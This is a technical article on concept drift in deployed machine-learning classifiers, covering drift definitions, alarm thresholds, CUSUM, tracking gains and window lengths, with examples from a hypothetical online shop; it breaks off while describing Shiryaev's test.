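# Concept drift, abrupt shift and new classes: how strongly a deployed model should react to change

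## How the data of a deployed model change

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model receives after deployment. Most models learn from a fixed set of past examples and then process new ones for months or years, on the assumption that the new examples resemble the old. But customer habits, fraud tactics, diseases and tax laws change, and a model that nobody updates tends to get worse. Researchers have developed many methods for detecting such changes and updating models in response. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how strongly a model should react, because one that reacts too little goes out of date, while one that reacts too much fits noise or loses things it had learned correctly.

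### A classifier and its stream

An online shop might receive about 1,000 customer messages a day. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, sorts the messages into billing, delivery and returns, and each message goes to the matching team. The model's stream consists of the messages in order of arrival and their correct labels, which come later. The model labels a message within a second, but the shop learns the true category only when an employee closes the case, perhaps three days later.

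Delays of this kind are normal and often much longer. *Classifier Ensembles for Detecting Concept Change in Streaming Data* (Kuncheva, 2008) gives the example of a bank that finds out two years after its loan decision whether the applicant was a good risk. Some labels never arrive. A lender, for example, learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepted, so the model's decisions determine which of its errors are discovered (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*).

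Over a year, the shop's data change in three ways. The first is a gradual drift in customers' wording, which takes months. Fewer people write that a parcel has not arrived and more write that the tracking is stuck, while "credit", which used to mean a credit card, comes to mean the store credit that the shop gives for returned goods. The second is an abrupt shift. On 1 March the shop changes its policy and starts sending complaints about goods damaged in transit to returns instead of the delivery team. Customers write the same messages as before, but the right label for some of them is now different. The third is a new class, a category that occurs in the stream but is missing from the model's set of labels. In the autumn the shop begins to sell a smart doorbell, and people write because they cannot connect it to their home network. The model has only three labels, none of which fits these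 messages, so it labels all of them wrongly.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

A little probability notation describes all three cases. Let X stand for an input, here the text of a message, and Y for its true label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of message and label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which messages come in and how often. P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given message. These probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, because "I want my money back" may concern a double charge or a returned kettle. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a concept as the joint distribution at a given time, so a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X) is a change of concept.

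The shop's policy change alters P(Y | X) but not P(X). The drift in wording alters both, because new phrases appear and an old word changes its meaning. The doorbell also alters both, because new kinds of message arrive and a label that had zero probability now has a positive probability. An input shift changes only P(X), so different inputs occur but the right label for each input stays the same.

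An input shift can be harmless. Suppose the shop launches a phone app, and the share of messages that customers type on phones rises from 30% to 60%. If the model sorts 95% of phone messages and 95% of emails correctly, its accuracy stays at 95% whatever the share of phone messages. If it sorts only 85% of phone messages correctly, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89%, even though no rule has changed and the model has not become worse at either kind of message.

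Kuncheva gives a geometrical example. Two equally common classes form two bell-shaped clouds of points, and the classifier's dividing line runs halfway between them. The clouds then move apart, symmetrically about the line. The inputs have changed a great deal, yet the old line is still the best possible one. (Strictly, P(Y | X) changes a little as well, because points near the line become less ambiguous, but the more probable label of every point remains the same.)

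Monitoring only a model's inputs can be misleading. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that classify tabular data, calls a shift benign if the inputs change but the model's performance does not suffer. It points out that methods that only compare the distribution of new inputs with that of the training data are sensitive to benign shifts as well as harmful ones, because they ignore the labels.

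Whether an input shift harms a model's predictions depends on how well the training data cover the new inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital's patients become somewhat younger, the model still predicts well, because its training data contained many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, the model fails, even though the relation between age and risk has not changed. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would change that relation, P(Y | X), itself.

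An input shift doesn't change the best label for any input, so it can raise a model's error only by sending more inputs to regions where the model is weak or the labels are ambiguous. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) illustrate a harmful input shift with two classes, one of which moves towards the other, and draw a new optimal boundary between them. But if the optimal boundary has moved, P(Y | X) has changed for the inputs between the old and new boundaries, so the example does not meet their own definition.

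A policy change, by contrast, leaves no trace in the messages. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) notes that in image recognition, the distribution of the images may stay exactly the same when someone revises the labelling rule, in which case no test on unlabelled images can reveal the revision. The shop must either wait for labels or use what it already knows. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) deals with revisions that are openly available, and derives the changes to past labels directly from the new rule. A shop that changes its own policy has the new rule available, provided that whoever changes the policy tells whoever runs the model.

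Even with labels, a rising error rate does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at handling any category. For example, the share of delivery messages rises before Christmas. If the model makes more mistakes on delivery than on billing, its overall error rate rises too, although it handles each category as well as it did in November. Prati and de Faria warn that common monitors of the error rate can raise false alarms in this situation.

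### Gradual, abrupt, recurring and brief change

Words such as "gradual" and "abrupt" are hard to apply in practice. Webb and colleagues replaced these informal descriptions with definitions based on two measurable quantities, duration and magnitude. Duration is the time a change takes. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions before and after the change, and the analyst chooses the distance measure. Webb and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

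Under these definitions, a stream is a series of stable concepts with transitions between them. A concept is stable if the distribution does not change at all for at least a time φ. The other conditions depend on this one.

| Kind of change | Condition | Cut-off to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The transition between two successive stable concepts takes at most δ | δ, a duration |
| Gradual | During the transition, the distribution moves by at most μ over any period of length ν | μ, a distance, and ν, a duration |
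| Recurring | Two stable concepts at different times have distance zero | φ, through the meaning of "stable" |
| Blip | A concept displaces the dominant one for a very short time, at most β | β, a duration |
| Minor or major | The distance between successive stable concepts is below γ (minor) or at least γ (major) | γ, a distance |

The paper gives a one-day sale, such as Cyber Monday, as an example of a blip, and the seasons as an example of recurrence. Its formula for a blip does not quite match its description, because the formula limits the time between the end of one concept and the start of the next, which is already the condition for an abrupt change. The paper's list of symbols suggests a better reading, in which β limits the total time from leaving the original concept to returning to it.

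None of the cut-offs has a natural value. Suppose that the shop introduces its new policy over five days, one group of employees at a time. The change is abrupt if δ is two weeks but not if δ is one day. If the distribution moves by 0.06 over any single day, the change is also gradual when ν is one day and μ is 0.1. A change can be both abrupt and gradual because δ limits the length of the whole transition, while μ limits the size of the steps within it. If the analyst sets ν at a week, which is longer than the transition, there is no period to check and the condition for gradual change holds automatically. Recurrence also needs a cut-off in practice, because nobody can establish from a finite sample that two distributions are exactly equal.

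The drift an observer sees also depends on how they divide up the data. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) consider a quantity whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. An observer who compares the first half of the record with the second finds averages about 5 apart, half the true distance between the two ends, and mistakes the steady climb for two separate concepts. They conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, because what a detector finds depends on the window and because in practice people can rarely verify whether a real change took place. This is a good reason to doubt that an alarm reflects a real change, but a weaker objection to using alarms to prompt decisions, if those decisions turn out well on average.

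For such decisions, it is useful to compare how long a change takes with the time needed to detect or learn it. A change of concept is a gradual drift if it takes a long time by comparison, and an abrupt shift if it takes a short time. If the shop needs 20,000 labelled messages, or 20 days, to recognise and learn its new policy, the five-day introduction is an abrupt shift. If 500 messages are enough, the shop can follow the same introduction step by step as a gradual drift.

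### A disputed vocabulary

"Concept drift" usually means any change in P(X, Y), as it does for Webb and colleagues and in the review by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Learning under Concept Drift*. Some papers, including *When to Retrain* (2026), use the term only for a change in P(Y | X). The shop's new phone users cause no concept drift under that narrower definition.

The term "concept shift" is used even less consistently. In *Concept Drift Detection and Model Selection with Simulated Recurrence*, Sobolewski and Woźniak (2013) use it for a sudden change, in contrast to a gradual one. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it without reference to speed, as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same, in problems where the inputs determine the label. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use it for the appearance of new classes, although their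 formal definition, any change in P(Y | X), would also cover the policy change. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, a survey of the terms in use, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) found "concept shift" used for sudden drift, for a change in P(Y | X) and for any change in the joint distribution.

Other terms are also used inconsistently. Input shift is also called "covariate shift" or "virtual drift", but Webb and colleagues call any change in P(X) "covariate drift", and "pure covariate drift" if P(Y | X) stays the same. The survey by Bayram and colleagues calls the appearance of new classes "concept-evolution", while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it "semantic shift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "gradual" in a narrower sense, for drift in which two concepts coexist for a while and the new one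 supplies a growing share of the observations, as when the shop's employees switch to the new policy one group after another. It calls drift "incremental" when a single concept evolves continuously, like the customers' wording. Both are gradual drift in the broad sense if they last long enough.

A method tested on "concept shift" may detect sudden changes or reject unfamiliar inputs, and neither kind of method can replace the other. It is safer to name the specific property: "abrupt shift" for the speed of a change, "new class" for a missing label, and "input shift" for a change in P(X) alone. These properties can combine. Messages about the doorbell might arrive in large numbers on launch day or gradually over half a year, and they would form a new class in both cases.

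### Alarms, delays and the cost of reacting

Many operators add a monitor, a separate procedure that tracks a deployed model's errors or inputs and raises alarms. The shop's monitor might compute the share of wrongly sorted messages among the last 500 with known labels and raise an alarm when this share passes a threshold of 8%. A false alarm is one raised when no change has occurred. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes. Some delay is unavoidable because the evidence for a change arrives after it. Late labels add to the delay. If 1,000 messages arrive a day and their labels take three days, 3,000 messages pass before the monitor receives the first evidence of the new policy.

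Kuncheva shows both false alarms and detection delay in a small simulation. The distribution changes after observation 400, and the detector uses a window of 20 observations. It raises false alarms at observations 299 to 302, then detects the real change at observation 414, a delay of 14, and keeps raising alarms until observation 426. To score a detector's alarms, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count an alarm as true if it falls within a set period after a change and ignore repeated alarms within that period. They count every other alarm as false, including one that comes too late after a real change.

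Measurements by Iovine and colleagues show a trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. They ran several detectors on the errors of a simple classifier, naive Bayes, using an artificial stream with gradual changes. ADWIN, a detector that compares older with newer errors, raised a false alarm about every 9,700 observations, took 518 observations on average to detect a change, and missed 40% of the changes. DDM, which reacts when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far, raised a false alarm only about every 238,000 observations, but it took almost 2,700 observations to detect a change and missed 70% of the changes. The figures also depend on the classifier, since DDM raised a false alarm every 1,400 observations when a decision tree replaced naive Bayes.

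Judging a monitor only by the accuracy of the model it helps to update can be misleading, because a monitor can score well without having detected any change. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that detectors that fire more often tend to produce better accuracy, up to a point, simply because each alarm leads to retraining on recent data.

The amount of data behind each decision matters as much as the threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. At its usual threshold, the population stability index, a histogram comparison common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds for other detectors reduced both false alarms and detections, but the paper's appendix lists the same false-alarm counts with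 and without the stricter thresholds, so this result is hard to rely on.

Alarms matter because people or programs act on them. Underreaction is the error or other harm from adapting less, or later, than a change warrants. Overreaction is the error or other harm from adapting to noise, or from adapting more than a change warrants. A slow alarm leads to underreaction and a false alarm often leads to overreaction, but a system can also overreact to a real change, as the shop would if it rebuilt its model around the messages of Cyber Monday. Webb and colleagues note that a system that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy if it cannot restore the old model afterwards.

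Underreaction can occur even while accuracy is improving. Kuncheva describes two classes, one of which moves away from the dividing line. The old classifier then makes fewer errors than before, but a new one would make far fewer still. Iovine and colleagues hold instead that only a loss of performance calls for action and that improvements should not trigger alarms. Their rule spares operators many interruptions but misses these chances to reduce errors further.

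No single threshold minimises both detection delay and false alarms, because the monitor's statistic also varies by chance. A lower threshold detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose each policy change makes the shop's model misroute 100 messages a day until an alarm, and a false alarm causes as much trouble as 300 misrouted messages. A low threshold detects a change after two days and gives a false alarm every 20 days. A high threshold takes six days and gives a false alarm every 200 days. With one policy change a year, the low threshold causes as much trouble as about 5,700 misrouted messages a year, and the high one as much as about 1,150. With a policy change every week, the totals are about 15,900 and 31,700, so the low threshold is better.

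The same conflict arises in setting the gain of a model that updates continuously, without an alarm. The gain is the fraction by which an estimate moves towards each new observation. Faster or more plentiful labels can reduce both underreaction and overreaction. Changing the threshold or the gain reduces one only by increasing the other, and by how much depends on how often and how fast the stream changes.

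## Gradual drift: how much weight new data should get

The customers' wording drifts for months, and no single day stands out as the time to raise an alarm. The shop can manage without an alarm by treating gradual drift as a tracking problem. It updates an estimate with every new observation and only has to decide how fast old data should lose influence.

A model that updates only when a monitor detects drift responds late to gradual change. The system in *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud servers, works this way. In 20 cases where it did clearly worse than a naive baseline, the usual problem was that updates started 30 to 50 steps after a gradual drift began. The delay did little harm over the whole gradual-drift test, where the mean absolute error was 0.1678, against 0.1687 for a variant that made the same number of updates on a fixed schedule.

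### The best gain for a random drift

The shop gets about 25 messages a day containing the word "credit" and wants to track the share that mean store credit. If the true share is near 50%, the share in one day's 25 messages typically differs from it by 10 percentage points by chance. Suppose the true share moves up or down at random by about 1 point a day.

In general, let x be the true value, which changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each observation y equals x plus independent noise with variance r. With a gain of a, the estimate m changes as follows:

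new m = old m + a × (y − old m)

Let V be the expected squared error of the estimate once it has settled into a steady state. Before the next observation x moves, which raises the expected squared error of the old estimate to V + q. The update then keeps a fraction 1 − a of the old error and takes on a fraction a of the new noise. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and in the steady state the sum must equal V again:

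V = (1 − a)²(V + q) + a²r

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − a)²q + a²r] / [a(2 − a)]

Raising the gain shrinks the part with q, which represents underreaction, and increases the part with r, which represents overreaction. With ten percentage points as the unit, the shop's example has r = 1 and q = 0.01.

| Gain | Underreaction | Overreaction | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
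| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 7.1 points |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.118 | 3.4 points |
| 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 5.8 points |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

To find the best gain, write P for V + q, the expected squared error just before an observation. The expression (1 − a)²P + a²r is smallest when a = P/(P + r), so the best gain weighs the uncertainty of the old estimate against the noise in the new observation. Putting this gain back into the equation for V gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and therefore

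K = P / (P + r), with P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2

In the example, P is 0.105 and the best gain, K, is 0.095. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formulas for the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noise. It shows that in the steady state this filter is identical to exponential smoothing, in which an observation's weight shrinks by a constant factor at each time step. The weight halves about every seven days at a gain of 0.095, and about every 69 days at a gain of 0.01.

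Only the ratio of q to r matters, because multiplying both by the same number multiplies P by that number and leaves K unchanged. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, write the gain as a function of this ratio alone. With s = q/r,

K = [√(s² + 4s) − s] / 2

For small s, the best gain is close to √s, so quadrupling the drift variance only doubles it. The shop therefore needs only a rough estimate of the ratio. In the table, roughly halving the gain raises the expected squared error by about a quarter, and doubling the gain raises it by about a third. The shop can estimate q and r from past records, since the difference between two observations k days apart has variance kq + 2r. This variance comes mostly from r over short gaps and mostly from q over long ones.

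Labels that arrive three days late add 3q, or 0.03, to the expected squared error because the true share keeps moving in the meantime, but they do not change the best gain. A new tracker should start with a larger gain because it has no old estimate worth keeping. In Donker van Heel and Shephard's recursion, the gain for the shop's example starts at 1, falls to 0.50 at the second observation and reaches 0.13 at the tenth.

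### Drift that keeps its direction

Random steps partly cancel out, but a trend accumulates. If the share of store-credit messages rises by 1 point every day, an estimate with a gain of 0.095 ends up 9.5 points behind, and its expected squared error is about 0.95, ten times as large as under random drift. The best gain for this steady rise is about 0.28, nearly three times the best gain for random steps of the same size, and it reduces the expected squared error to 0.23.

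Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a bound that covers both kinds of movement. For a quantity that the tracker observes directly, with independent noise, it limits the average squared error over T steps to

(squared starting error)/(aT) + ar/(2 − a) + d/a²

where d is the average squared step of the true value. The noise term is the same as in the formula for random drift. The movement term is larger, because it allows for the worst case, in which the steps all point the same way. When the starting error is negligible, the gain that roughly minimises the bound is (2d/r)^(1/3), or 0.27 for the steady rise. It grows with the cube root of the ratio of movement to noise, while the best gain for random drift grows with the square root.

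Khodadadian also proves that, for Gaussian noise and a certain range of drift, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even one that also uses later observations. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the result establishes how the error grows with noise and drift but bounds its size only loosely. Noise that persists from one observation to the next makes tracking harder and calls for a smaller gain. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, the recommended gain falls by about 30%.

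The same trade-off applies to stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. It changes a model's parameters a little after each batch of examples, and its step size plays the role of the gain. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) find a noise term proportional to the step size and a drift term inversely proportional to its square, so the best step size again follows a cube root. Momentum, a common addition to the method, repeats part of the previous update, often 90%, to smooth out noise. Under drift, the earlier updates point to where the best parameters used to be. Sahu and colleagues prove that this adds a lag, and that the penalty in their bounds grows without limit as the repeated part approaches 100%. Their theory assumes a loss function with a single, bowl-shaped minimum,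 which deep networks do not have, but their experiments with a small neural network showed the same pattern.

A tracker can also estimate the trend. Qin and colleagues track the rate of change as a second quantity, which reduces the lag and lets the filter average over a longer period. This helps as long as the trend continues.

### How long a window should be

Many models have no gain to set. Their operators retrain them from time to time on the most recent n examples and discard the rest, so the choice is about the length of this window. Suppose the distribution moves by at most D per step. An estimate from n examples has a sampling error of order 1/√n, and the oldest examples come from a distribution up to about nD away from the current one. The total error is of order

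√(1/n) + nD

The model overreacts to noise if the window has only a few examples, and underreacts to change if the window is so long that most of its examples are old. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best length, n = (1/(2D))^(2/3). For D = 0.001, this is about 63 examples, with an error of 0.19. The error would be 0.33 with 10 examples and 1.03 with 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to how the window should scale with drift than to its exact length. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the best window is a hundred times longer. At the shop, D = 0.000001 per message would mean a window of about 6,300 messages, or six days.

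Complex models need longer windows. For classifiers, the sampling error becomes √(ν/n), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The best window then grows with the cube root of ν. If ν is 100 and D is 0.001, the best window is about 290 examples, and both drift error and sampling error are larger than for a simpler model.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports an experiment in which an anomaly-detection neural network used windows of 100 to 2,000 examples. Window size hardly mattered before the drift, because the network had already learned from earlier data. After the drift, the network with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with 100 but ended up with better results. A window of 1,000 adapted much faster than 2,000 and had the second-best final performance. The best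 window size therefore also depends on how long the new situation lasts.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires D, which operators rarely know. They cannot simply measure it either, because each step supplies just one example from that step's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift at all. For a family of classifiers, their algorithm works as follows:

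1. Start with a window of n = 1, the newest labelled example.
2. Compare the newest n examples with the newest 2n. For every classifier in the family, take the difference between its error rates on the two sets, and note the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most 4S(n), double n and go back to step 2. S(n) is an upper limit on the sampling error with n examples, and it falls roughly as 1/√n.
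4. If the difference is larger, or if there are fewer than 2n examples, stop and train on the newest n.

Doubling the window always reduces the sampling error, so it helps unless the older examples add too much drift error. If every classifier has similar error rates on the last n and the last 2n examples, Mazzetto and Upfal can prove that their error bound is no worse for 2n examples than for n. If some classifier's error rates on the two sets are very different, sampling error alone cannot explain the difference. At least one of the last 2n distributions must then differ from the current one by more than S(n), and every longer window would include it.

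Mazzetto and Upfal carry out step 2 with a single training run instead of testing every classifier, of which there may be infinitely many. They flip the labels of the newer n examples, keep those of the older n, and look for the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined set. If nothing has changed, the flipped labels contradict the original ones and no classifier can do much better than chance. A classifier that does well must make more errors on the newer examples than on the older ones when judged by the original labels, which is the difference the test is meant to detect.

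The algorithm's guarantee is based on the sum of two terms for each window, the sampling error and the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window. With a probability that the user chooses, say 95%, the algorithm's error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest such sum for any window, apart from a very small extra term for testing several windows. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If there is no drift, the algorithm keeps doubling the window until it uses at least half of the history.

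The adaptive algorithm can even outperform a window based on the true drift per step, D. In an example by Mazzetto and Upfal, the correct labels for two small groups of inputs switch back and forth, so the distribution moves by D at every step, but past distributions are never further than D from the current one. With D = 0.001, the usual formula gives a window on the order of 100 examples and an error of about 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use a much longer window, and its error approaches the order of 0.001.

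The guarantee requires no assumption about the drift, but it does require the examples to be independent, which is doubtful if one customer writes five times about the same parcel. The sampling error must also fall at the assumed rate, and the user must know the constants in S(n). The training run in step 2 must find the best classifier, which is computationally hard for many families of classifiers. An approximation with a known accuracy is enough, but it weakens the guarantee. The algorithm also needs labels, so if they take three days to arrive, it chooses a good window for the distribution of three days ago.

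The constants are a practical weakness. If both constants in S(n) are 1 and the failure probability is 5%, the algorithm cannot stop before n = 4,096, however large the change, because until then 4S(n) exceeds the largest difference the comparison can produce. At n = 65,536 it still tolerates a difference of almost 10 percentage points. Mazzetto and Upfal acknowledge that their limit on the sampling error can be loose for a particular distribution, since it must hold for every distribution. The algorithm's formal guarantee doesn't require knowing the drift in advance, but an operator who wants to follow a fast drift would have to lower the threshold and give up that guarantee.

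*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to avoid choosing a memory length. It uses wavelets, which describe a sequence through the differences between neighbouring stretches of various lengths. The method sets small differences to zero as probable noise, shrinks the others, and reconstructs the latest value from what remains. With the simplest wavelets, its guarantee is similar to Mazzetto and Upfal's, up to logarithmic factors, and a classifier needs only one training run instead of one for each doubling of the memory length. More elaborate wavelets can also represent a trend compactly, so the method need not discard old data when there is a steady rise. The noise level still has to be known.

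Khodadadian instead runs several trackers side by side, with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and averages their estimates, giving more weight to those that have been accurate. For 1,000 steps, 11 trackers are enough. The total expected squared error exceeds that of the best tracker by at most an amount that grows extremely slowly with the number of steps. To score the trackers, the method needs one extra unbiased observation of the true value at every step. The shop could set aside some of its labelled messages for this, but it would then have fewer for the trackers.

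### Frequencies when new categories appear

Drift can also change which categories exist. When Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm estimates how often each category occurs, it needs a fixed set of categories whose size is known in advance. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out that this does not suit an online retailer, whose range of products keeps changing. His new algorithm allows any number of categories, even infinitely many, and lets them appear and disappear.

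The algorithm estimates the sampling error from the data. For each window, it adds up the square roots of the observed frequencies and divides by √n. If a shop has 10,000 products but a handful account for nearly all sales, this estimate is much lower than a limit based on 10,000 categories, so a shorter window is enough. Because the estimated error no longer falls at a known rate, the algorithm compares each longer window with several shorter ones instead of just the previous one. It stops when two windows differ by more than sampling error can explain.

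If the shop's employees label closed cases "doorbell", the algorithm can estimate how common such cases are, even though nobody listed the category beforehand. But it only counts categories that someone has already identified. It doesn't train a classifier and can't recognise a doorbell message from its text.

The estimate for a new category can also be poor, because the guarantee covers the total error over all categories. Suppose doorbell messages make up 2% of the stream from launch day, which changes the overall distribution by only 0.02. With a failure probability of 5%, the algorithm's allowance for sampling error stays above 0.02 until the window holds roughly 250,000 messages, or 250 days of the shop's mail. In the first weeks, the algorithm may therefore combine the new messages with months of older ones and estimate a share far below 2% without violating its guarantee.

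### Where a constant gain fails

A constant gain suits only one pace of change. Suppose a promotion raises the share of store-credit messages by 30 points overnight. With a gain of 0.095, the estimate is still 15 points too low after a week and 3 points too low after 23 days. In Khodadadian's bound, a change that happens in one step adds 100 times as much to the movement term as the same change spread evenly over 100 steps. In quiet periods, the same gain is too high. If the share stays constant for 100 days, the estimate has a typical error of 2.2 points, compared with 1 point for a plain average of those days, because daily noise keeps moving the estimate.

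One remedy is to let the gain vary. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, allows the ratio of drift to noise to change over time and runs a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, favouring those that best explain the data. He applies the method to inflation forecasts. Qin and colleagues, who track how often events such as nerve impulses occur, tie the gain to the estimated rate of events. With their standard settings, the filter averages over about 3.2 seconds when there is one event per second, and over 0.32 seconds when there are 100. They note that such a rule can fail after a long silence, when the estimated rate is zero. The filter then assumes that there is no drift, its gain shrinks towards zero, and it cannot follow the events when they resume. They solve this by restoring a high level of uncertainty as soon as the first new event arrives.

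If all the change comes in jumps, even the best constant gain wastes much of the data. Suppose the share stays the same except that each day it has a 1 in 900 chance of jumping 30 points up or down. The average squared movement per day is again 0.01, so the formula gives a best gain and an expected squared error of 0.095 each, the same as for the random daily drift. If the shop knew the date of every jump and averaged only the observations since the latest one, the error would be below 0.01. Because it does not know the dates, it needs an alarm that can find them in the data.

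## Abrupt shift: how to set an alarm threshold

The standard alarm for abrupt shifts is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954. Factories at the time used control charts to check each measurement separately. This is a slow way to detect a small change, because most individual measurements still look normal after the change. CUSUM instead adds up weak evidence from many measurements.

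### CUSUM step by step

Suppose the shop's model normally mislabels 5% of messages, and a policy change would raise this to 15%, adding 100 errors a day. An error is three times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, and a correct label is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, times as probable. The natural logarithm of each ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, measures how strongly one observation indicates a shift. It is 1.10 for an error and −0.11 for a correct label.

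CUSUM keeps a running total, W:

1. Start with W = 0.
2. When a label arrives, add its log-likelihood ratio to W.
3. If W is now below 0, reset it to 0.
4. If W is above the threshold b, raise an alarm. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If f₀(y) and f₁(y) are the probabilities of an observation y before and after the shift, then

new W = max(0, old W + log[f₁(y)/f₀(y)])

One error raises W by almost as much as ten correct labels lower it. While the error rate is 5%, W loses 0.05 per message on average and keeps returning to 0. Once the rate is 15%, W gains an average of 0.07 per message. Without the reset, W would be near −5,000 after 100,000 messages at the 5% rate. If a policy change then raised the rate to 15%, W would need about 72,000 more messages to return to 0.

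### False alarms and detection delay

Each time W leaves 0, it either falls back to 0 or reaches b. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio (before taking logarithms) averages 1 however many observations it covers, so its chance of ever climbing to e^b is at most 1 in e^b. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b attempts on average, and each attempt takes at least one observation:

mean time to false alarm ≥ e^b

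If the shop wants at least 10,000 messages between false alarms on average, a threshold of log 10,000, or 9.2, is enough.

After a shift, W rises by an average of I per observation, where I is the mean log-likelihood ratio under the new distribution. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as data from the new one become easier to distinguish from data from the old one. In the shop's case, I is 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07. The detection delay is roughly

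b/I

which is 131 messages for b = 9.2. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the shop has to raise b by only 2.3, which adds 33 messages to the delay. The wait for labels adds another 3,000 messages.

Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones. If the mean of normally distributed data moves by μ standard deviations, I equals μ²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The rise is invisible in the plot, and a good detector needs about 500 observations to find it.

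CUSUM requires both distributions, but the shop can estimate only f₀ from its records and rarely knows f₁ in advance. If it sets up the monitor for a rise to 15% and the error rate rises only to 9%, W still tends to fall, and an alarm may take a very long time. The safest choice for f₁ is the smallest change worth detecting. The shop can also try every possible f₁ at each step and use the one that fits best. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a large family of distributions, this method is asymptotically as fast as knowing f₁, but the monitor has to store past observations and reprocess them at each step.

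### What the optimality results cover

The statistician Gary Lorden developed the first worst-case theory of this problem in 1971. *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of his work by Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), describes his criterion. Among all methods whose mean time to false alarm is at least G, the best is the one with the shortest expected delay in the worst case. The worst case is the combination of shift time and preceding data that makes the expected delay longest. For CUSUM, it is a shift that occurs while W is at 0.

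Lorden proved that for large G, no method can have a worst-case delay much below log(G)/I, and that CUSUM with b = log G achieves about this delay. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every G, if the operator chooses b so that the mean time to false alarm equals G. Finding that b usually takes a simulation, because e^b is only a lower bound on that mean time.

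Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure of delay somewhat pessimistic. According to a later result by Moustakides, it corresponds to an opponent who watches the data and times the shift to do the most harm. This is a reasonable model of a fraudster who probes a bank's defences, but not of the shop's policy changes, which management doesn't time to evade the monitor.

Other methods can detect a shift faster than CUSUM when its timing is not the worst case. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a rise of half a standard deviation and set CUSUM and three other detectors to a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the other three were faster for shifts that came later in the stream. Two of those three were versions of a test that uses the change rate.

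### Shiryaev's test

In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the time of the shift as random. His test assumes that, as long as no shift has happened, each step has the same probability p of bringing one. It then tracks S, the probability that the shift has already happened:

1. Before each observation, raise S to S′ = S + (1 − S)p, because the shift may occur at this step.
2. After the observation, compute its likelihood ratio L = f₁(y)/f₀(y) and apply Bayes' rule: new S = S′L / (S′L + 1 − S′).
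3. Raise an alarm if S has reached a chosen level A.

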